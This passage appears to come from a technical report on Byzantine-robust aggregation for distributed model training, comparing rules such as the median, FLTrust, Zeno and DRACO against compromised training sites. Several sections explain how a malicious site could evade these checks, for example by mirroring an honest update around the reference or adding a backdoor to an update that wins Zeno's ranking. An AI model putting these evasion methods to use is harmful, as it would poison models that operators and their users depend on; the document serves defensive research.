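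In the previous example, the chance of a single-site compromise was 5.4 percent with β at 0.1. At that level, the median of three would be worth using with a very large batch, but not with a batch near the critical size, even against a backdoor. With β at 0.9, the chance was 0.6 percent, and the median would not be worth using in any of these scenarios.

The last column matters because L depends on what the operator would do without the rule. A crude attack could do great damage to an unmonitored run, but an operator who monitors the run well and frequently saves copies of the model would lose little. The case for a rule therefore depends on attacks that monitoring would miss, which robust rules handle least well.

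Malkani's medical data allow a check with measured losses. The study used six participants in the two groups below, and the figures cover attacks by the largest participant. C is the number of points a rule loses without an attacker, and L is how many fewer points it loses than the plain average when the attack begins. Every participant has an equal vote.

| Rule | Breast cancer: C | Breast cancer: L | Break-even | Skin lesions: C | Skin lesions: L | Break-even |
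|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.8 | 14.6 | 19% | 5.3 | 7.8 | 68% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.5 | 15.3 | 10% | 3.1 | 7.7 | 40% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.8 | 13.8 | 6% | 1.6 | 7.6 | 21% |
| Centered clipping | 0.1 | 10.2 | 1% | 0.2 | 5.8 | 3% |

Centered clipping prevents the least loss in both groups but has by far the lowest break-even probability, because it does almost no harm when every site is honest. When an attack is unlikely, avoiding harm in honest training matters more than having the strongest protection. However, Malkani set the clipping radius using tests with honest hospitals, and an operator would need similar measurements it could trust.

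The usual trade-off is reversed on the heart data. The median beat the plain average by 1.9 points when no site attacked, but trailed it by 1.5 points when Cleveland did. An operator working with these data might choose the median for its accuracy without an attack, but not as protection against Cleveland.

### One owner, or several that distrust one another

A company that owns all its sites has good reasons to authenticate them and keep the plain average. Authentication is inexpensive, leaves training unchanged and works with two sites. The company can also choose its staff, inspect its machines and stop the run. Its sites probably share enough software and administrators that a serious intruder would reach several of them. A robust rule would then fail to stop the attack, and it would make training worse in every round, even those without an attack. If the company worries about a single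 bad site, it can use the robust result as an alarm and continue to train on the average.

This argument is weaker for the companies that keep their sites well separated. An employee at one data center may have valid keys there and no access elsewhere, and everything that employee sends would pass authentication. An alarm might also miss small changes, so an aggregation rule that limits them in every round could be worth a few percent of the computing bill.

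A robust rule is much easier to justify when several organizations share a training run. Gorbunov and colleagues consider small groups that pool their computers to train a model none could train alone, where any one group can ruin the model. Because the members have separate staff and systems, one break-in is less likely to reach them all. A member may also have its own reasons to tamper with the model, and authentication doesn't prevent it from doing so under its own name.

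Such a group also has to decide who runs the aggregator. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) calls a central server a governance bottleneck because its operator controls the training objective, the aggregation rule and the result. Rival companies or states would probably insist on signing their updates and repeating the aggregation themselves. To repeat it, they would need to see one another's updates, which can reveal information about private training data.

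GISKARD avoids this by using cryptography to compute an approximate median without revealing individual updates to anyone. It still relies on authenticated connections and a shared public-key system. It also requires fewer than a quarter of participants to be Byzantine, so a group would need at least five sites to tolerate one Byzantine site. Touat and colleagues designed it for very large networks and tested it with up to a million participants, so its main advantage, low traffic per participant, would matter little to a group of five.

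Rivals may have trouble accepting any robust rule, even a mathematically sound one. If one state's data are mostly in a language that the others rarely use, its honest updates will look unusual and the rule will discount them. That state would pay for part of the run and have little influence on the model. Malkani's results show how this can remove the reason to take part. Some skin lesion centers lost up to 42 points of accuracy on their own patients by leaving the collaboration. But under the weighted median, which always followed the largest center, the other five lost at most 0.7 points by leaving.

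Allies could also act together, so a group of five states that includes two allies has to plan for two Byzantine sites and accept a much weaker guarantee. A group of four that includes two allies has no guarantee.

Two rival states that split a training run between two data centers are the hardest to protect, though they may have the most reason to want protection. Signatures would let each state prove what the other sent, and both could verify the average, but neither could prove from the updates alone that the other had cheated.

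## Can a trusted reference replace an honest majority?

The proof that no rule can protect two sites assumes that the aggregator has only the updates it receives. It may be able to tell an honest update from a false one if it also has information the attacker does not control. It could run a small computation on data the operator trusts and compare the sites' updates with the result, called a reference update. Or the operator could have several sites process the same data, so that honest sites should send the same answer.

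### How FLTrust uses a reference update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed a rule that judges each update by its direction. In every round, the aggregator takes these steps:

1. It starts from the same weights as the sites and trains on its own small, clean dataset for the same number of steps. The resulting change in the weights is the reference update, g₀.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between g₀ and each site's update gᵢ, and replaces negative values with zero. The result is the site's trust score, tᵢ.
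3. It rescales each update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score:

output = (t₁ḡ₁ + … + tₙḡₙ) / (t₁ + … + tₙ)

where ḡᵢ is the rescaled update.

Suppose there are two sites and the reference update is (2, 0). Site A honestly sends (4, 3). Site B computes (3, 4) but sends (−3, −4). The plain average is (0.5, −0.5), so B has cancelled most of A's update. FLTrust computes each update's cosine similarity with the reference, which is 0.8 for A and −0.6 for B. It sets B's negative score to zero, so B gets no weight. It then rescales A's update from length 5 to the reference's length of 2 and outputs (1.6, 1.2).

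The rescaling does the same job as a cap on update length, but the operator doesn't have to guess the right length. The clipping at zero is also essential. When Cao and colleagues left it out in a test on handwritten digits, the model's error rose from 5 to 28 percent with no attacker and to at least 90 percent under every attack. FLTrust also leaves the reference update out of the average. When the researchers included it with a trust score of 1, an attack designed for FLTrust raised the error to 94 percent, compared with 6 percent for the standard version.

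The main FLTrust experiments used six small datasets, 30 to 100 participants and 100 reference examples, with a fifth of the participants malicious. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FLTrust had an error of 20 percent under an attack designed to defeat it, while the median had an error of 82 percent under the same attack. The plain average had an error of 16 percent with no attacker.

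The reference data had to resemble the rest of the training data. When 80 percent of the CIFAR-10 reference examples came from a single class, the error was 90 percent even without an attacker, which is no better than guessing.

### Scoring updates by loss or distance

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, judged updates by whether they improve the model. For an update u at weights x, with learning rate γ, the score is

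score = loss(x) − loss(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

The first two terms measure how much the update would reduce the loss on a few trusted examples. The last term penalizes long updates, because a short bad update does less harm. The aggregator discards the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. The operator has to set b to at least the number of Byzantine sites, and at least one site must be honest.

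With two sites, Zeno must discard one update (b = 1), so it returns the higher-scoring update unchanged. If b equals the number of attackers, the lasting error in Xie and colleagues' theorem is proportional to the noise in an average of the honest sites. For two sites with one attacker, that is the noise of one honest site.

In CIFAR-10 experiments with 12 of 20 workers faulty, Zeno was the only rule tested that converged every time. The faulty workers trained on wrong labels or reversed their gradients, and did not adapt to Zeno's score.

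Scoring takes little computation. The tests used four examples per evaluation, while each worker trained on 100. With two sites, the aggregator would evaluate the loss three times, once at the current weights and once for each update. If training on an example takes three times as much computation as evaluating its loss, scoring adds about 2 percent to the sites' computation.

Cao and Lai, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, used distance instead. The aggregator computes a reference gradient g₀ and accepts a site's gradient g only if

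‖g − g₀‖ ≤ ξ‖g₀‖

where ξ is a threshold the operator chooses. It then averages the accepted gradients with g₀, giving more weight to those based on more data. If every site is Byzantine, the reference still keeps training roughly on course.

In one experiment, 60 of 100 workers reversed their gradients while training a model with 20 weights. The method reached a given loss in 140 steps, while gradient descent on the 1,000 reference examples alone took 300. The method therefore benefited from the 40 honest workers without prior information about which workers were honest. It also did better than gradient descent on the reference examples alone when 90 workers reversed their gradients.

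The theory does not guarantee this benefit. Cao and Lai note that, without a limit on the number of attackers, their worst-case bound is no tighter than the bound for training on the reference data alone. FLTrust's theorem holds for any number of attackers, but its error bound grows with √(d/m), where d is the number of weights and m is the number of reference examples. A 12-billion-parameter model would need about 43 billion reference examples just to reduce the main error term to the noise of a single example in a single direction.

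### An attacker who knows the reference

In the two-site example, B could do better by sending (4, −3), which is A's update reflected across the reference. Its cosine similarity is also 0.8, so FLTrust gives the two sites equal weight. B's update then cancels everything that A's update added to the reference, and FLTrust returns (1.6, 0).

*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) uses a similar attack to show that the reference data must stay secret. If the attacker can place false updates symmetrically around the reference, no method can tell which group is honest, and the result cannot be more accurate than the reference alone.

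The attack designed for FLTrust did little damage in Cao and colleagues' main tests, even though the attackers also had full knowledge of the reference. The 20 attackers in those tests could not cancel the updates of all 80 honest participants. With two sites, one attacker can cancel the only honest update by sending its mirror image.

Zeno avoids part of this problem by drawing its trusted examples only after the updates have arrived. An operator using FLTrust could instead choose the examples secretly and compute the reference while the sites train, because waiting for the updates first would delay every round.

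### Would a reference work in pretraining?

A laboratory training a language model can readily use these methods, because it already has the training data and can draw a reference sample with the same mix of languages and subjects. But that sample might not be clean, because language models train largely on web text. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider or a website has poisoned the reference data.

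The laboratory also needs trusted hardware that can run the full model. Unlike the syncer in Decoupled DiLoCo, the machines that compute a reference update would need accelerators. The people who administer these machines should not also administer the sites.

A reference gradient computed from a small batch is noisy. The table shows its expected cosine similarity to an honest gradient computed from a larger batch, assuming that the sites exchange gradients at every step, their data are shuffled, and the noise is independent.

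| Similarity between two honest sites | Reference batch as large as a site's | A tenth as large | A hundredth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

In a model with billions of weights, a similarity of 0.03 can be far above what chance would produce, so FLTrust could still accept an honest gradient and reject a reversed one. Its rescaling would need adjustment, though. In the case with a similarity of 0.03, noise makes the reference almost nine times as long as a site's gradient, and FLTrust would scale the honest gradients up to that length.

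When honest updates have low similarity to the reference, an attacker can also gain weight more easily. If the honest site scores 0.03, an attacker who knows the reference can send an update that scores 0.3 and receive 91 percent of the weight. The part of that update at right angles to the reference still has about 95 percent of the update's length, and the attacker can choose its direction.

An attacker who does not know the reference can still exploit the noise in honest gradients. At a similarity of 0.25 between sites, only half the length of an honest gradient lies along the true gradient. The attacker can estimate the true gradient from a large batch, match that half, and replace the noise with a constant push. Its expected score equals the honest site's, so it gets half the weight and adds a push about 43 percent as long as the reference gradient to the aggregate in every round.

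Outer gradients are even harder to compare with a reference. A reference that trains for as many steps as the sites, with equally large batches, is in effect another site. Its similarity to them should therefore match the measured values, which are about 0.3 at best and below zero at worst. If every honest update has a negative similarity, all the trust scores are zero and the formula divides by zero. Cao and colleagues' experiments did not test this, because participants took only one training step per round.

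Cao and Lai's distance test would be even less suitable. With ξ at 0.27, as in their first experiment, an update of the same length as the reference passes only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.96. If honest updates had a similarity of 0.3, the aggregator would reject them all and train on the reference alone. Raising ξ to 1.18 would admit these updates, but it would also admit an update that points directly against the reference and is up to 18 percent as long as the reference.

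Zeno's score does not depend on similarity, which makes it the most natural of the three for a DiLoCo run, where two outer gradients can be at right angles and still both reduce the loss. With two sites, however, Zeno discards one site's update every round, even when both are honest, so it loses the benefit of averaging.

### Updates that pass the test and still do harm

An attacker can also compete for Zeno's top score. A compromised site can train honestly, use a larger batch to get a less noisy update, and then add a backdoor. If its update reduces the loss more than the honest site's does, Zeno returns it in full, whereas a plain average would have halved it.

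The trusted examples are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they do not contain its trigger. In the aircraft-engine study, for example, the backdoored update barely changed the prediction error, so a loss test on ordinary records would probably have accepted it.

In FLTrust's own tests, backdoor attacks succeeded at most 3 percent of the time. But the attackers multiplied their updates by the number of participants, which FLTrust's rescaling undoes, and the honest majority diluted what remained. If one of two sites trains normally on data that include a backdoor, its update may have about the same length and trust score as the honest site's. FLTrust would then combine the two updates much as a plain average does.

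A reference therefore helps most against updates that visibly reverse or damage training. Detecting a backdoor would require trusted examples that happen to contain the trigger, or some other way of inspecting the model.

### Using the reference only where the sites disagree

Zhao and Wan tried to make a small reference more useful. Most of its noise is the sum of small errors across many weights, so the noise in any single direction is small. Their method looks for the directions in which the sites' updates vary most, since a damaging attack must cause large differences in some direction. It uses the reference in those directions and the sites' average in all the others.

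They tested the new method with 500 workers, 350 of them Byzantine, and 50 trusted examples. On a linear model with 100 or more weights, Zeno's score and the distance test no longer converged properly, but the new method did. In a paper of the same title, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that combining the two kinds of data gives much better results than using either alone, and that the error no longer grows with the square root of the number of weights.

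The proof requires the number of workers to grow in proportion to the number of weights, so it doesn't cover a few sites training a language model. Zhao and Wan acknowledge this limitation, although the method worked in their test on a digit classifier with about 25,000 weights.

In a simplified version of this idea with two sites, the aggregator outputs the point closest to the reference on the straight line through the two updates. The updates differ only along the direction of that line, so the aggregator uses the reference in that direction and keeps everything on which the updates agree.

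With A at (4, 3), B at (−3, −4) and the reference at (2, 0), this gives an output of (1.5, 0.5). If B instead sends (−3,000, −4,000), the output is about (1.84, 0.12), so sending an enormous vector gains the attacker very little.

The output's error relative to the true gradient is the same as A's in every direction perpendicular to the line. Along the line, it equals the reference's error in that direction, which is small if the attacker chose the line without knowing the reference. The output is therefore never much further from the true gradient than the honest site's update is. When both sites are honest and equally noisy, the output is close to their plain average, so the method loses little accuracy when there is no attack.

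This does not stop an attacker who makes small changes over many rounds. If B's update is about as far from the true gradient as A's, the output again lies near the midpoint, and B can push the model in a chosen direction by up to half the length of A's noise in each round. An attacker who knows the reference can also make the line pass through it, so that the output equals the noisy reference. The two-site version is an untested extrapolation. It assumes that the reference and the sites estimate the same gradient, which holds less well for outer gradients.

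### Having several sites repeat the same work

Redundancy needs no trusted data. When three sites repeat the same computation, a majority vote can identify a single faulty one.

The DRACO method recovers the exact gradient despite f Byzantine participants by assigning every piece of work to 2f + 1 participants. With 100 devices and 20 attackers, each device must compute 41 gradients per step instead of one, according to *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026).

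With three sites and one attacker, all three sites must each process the whole batch, so the run is no faster than on one site. With one attacker, four sites run 1.33 times as fast as one site, and five run 1.67 times as fast. If two of five sites may be Byzantine, all five must each process the whole batch.

With three sites, the operator can combine the results by taking their coordinate-wise median, without a special code. If two honest sites send identical updates and the third sends a false one, the median is the honest update. This also works for outer gradients, as long as the sites process the same batches in the same order. Small rounding differences can grow over hundreds of local steps, so exact agreement may require careful control of the software and hardware.

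Li and colleagues proposed cyclic gradient coding, a compromise that requires less computation. The operator divides each round's work into as many portions as there are sites and assigns each site d consecutive portions, wrapping around at the end. With three sites and d = 2, one site processes portions 1 and 2, another 2 and 3, and the last 3 and 1. The assignments change randomly every round. Each site averages the gradients from its portions, and the aggregator applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, to those averages.

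Because honest sites now share some of their work, their updates are closer together. Li and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between an honest update and the average over all portions falls to at most

(N − d) / (d(N − 1))

of the limit on the spread among the portions. For three sites with d = 2, this is a quarter. With five sites it is three eighths at d = 2 and one sixth at d = 3.

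The operator could also use the extra computation for larger batches of different data. The table compares the two choices for three sites, one of them Byzantine, assuming that each portion's gradient has independent noise with variance 1. The attacker's room equals the spread of the honest gradients, because the best possible robustness coefficient at three sites is 1.

| Work per site | Noise in the honest average | Attacker's room |
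|---|---|---|
| One portion | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two portions, all different | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two portions, shared cyclically | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Three portions, all different | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Three portions, the same at every site | 0.33 | 0 |

For the same amount of work, the two columns add up to the same total. Sharing portions leaves more random noise but gives the attacker less influence. This can be worthwhile over a long run, because random noise largely cancels out while a steady push from the attacker does not.

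Redundancy can also determine whether a convergence theorem applies. With three sites, one attacker and a trimmed mean whose exact coefficient is 1, the condition in Li and colleagues' theorem fails at redundancy d = 1 but holds at d = 2.

The experiments trained a linear model with 100 weights on 100 devices, 20 of them Byzantine. At d = 20, the final loss was close to DRACO's, with about half the computation. The attackers reversed and doubled their messages, so the result provides little evidence about subtler attacks.

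Both approaches require each site to access data it would not otherwise process. Cyclic gradient coding gives every device a copy of the full dataset, so it cannot be used where some data must stay at one site. Neither approach protects against poisoned training data, because honest sites will agree on the gradient of a poisoned example.

A trusted party can also recompute a random sample of the sites' work. It then knows the correct answer, so it can identify the site at fault even when there are only two sites. *SENTINEL* cautions that random checks may come too late, since some attacks damage training within a few steps.

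The table compares what the methods require. The extra computation is relative to a run in which each site processes different data once.

| Method | What it assumes | Does it work with two sites? | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Clean, representative and secret reference data, and honest updates that resemble the reference | Against reversed or oversized updates, but not hidden behavior | One reference update per round |
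| Zeno | Clean examples that the attacker cannot predict, and at least one honest site | Against updates that raise the loss, but the attacker may win the ranking | One loss evaluation per site, plus one, on a small batch |
| Cao and Lai's distance test | Honest updates very close to a clean reference | Only if similarity is high; otherwise it trains on the reference alone | One reference gradient per step |
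| Zhao and Wan's method | Secret reference data and a very large number of workers | Not under its theorem; the simplified version is untested | One reference gradient per step |
| DRACO | An honest majority and matching results from honest sites | No, it can only detect a disagreement | 2f times the original work, or 200% for one attacker |
| Cyclic gradient coding | An honest majority and a full copy of the data at every site | No | d − 1 times the original work, or 100% for d = 2 |
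| Spot recomputation | Trusted hardware and reproducible results | Yes, for the work it checks | The share of work recomputed |
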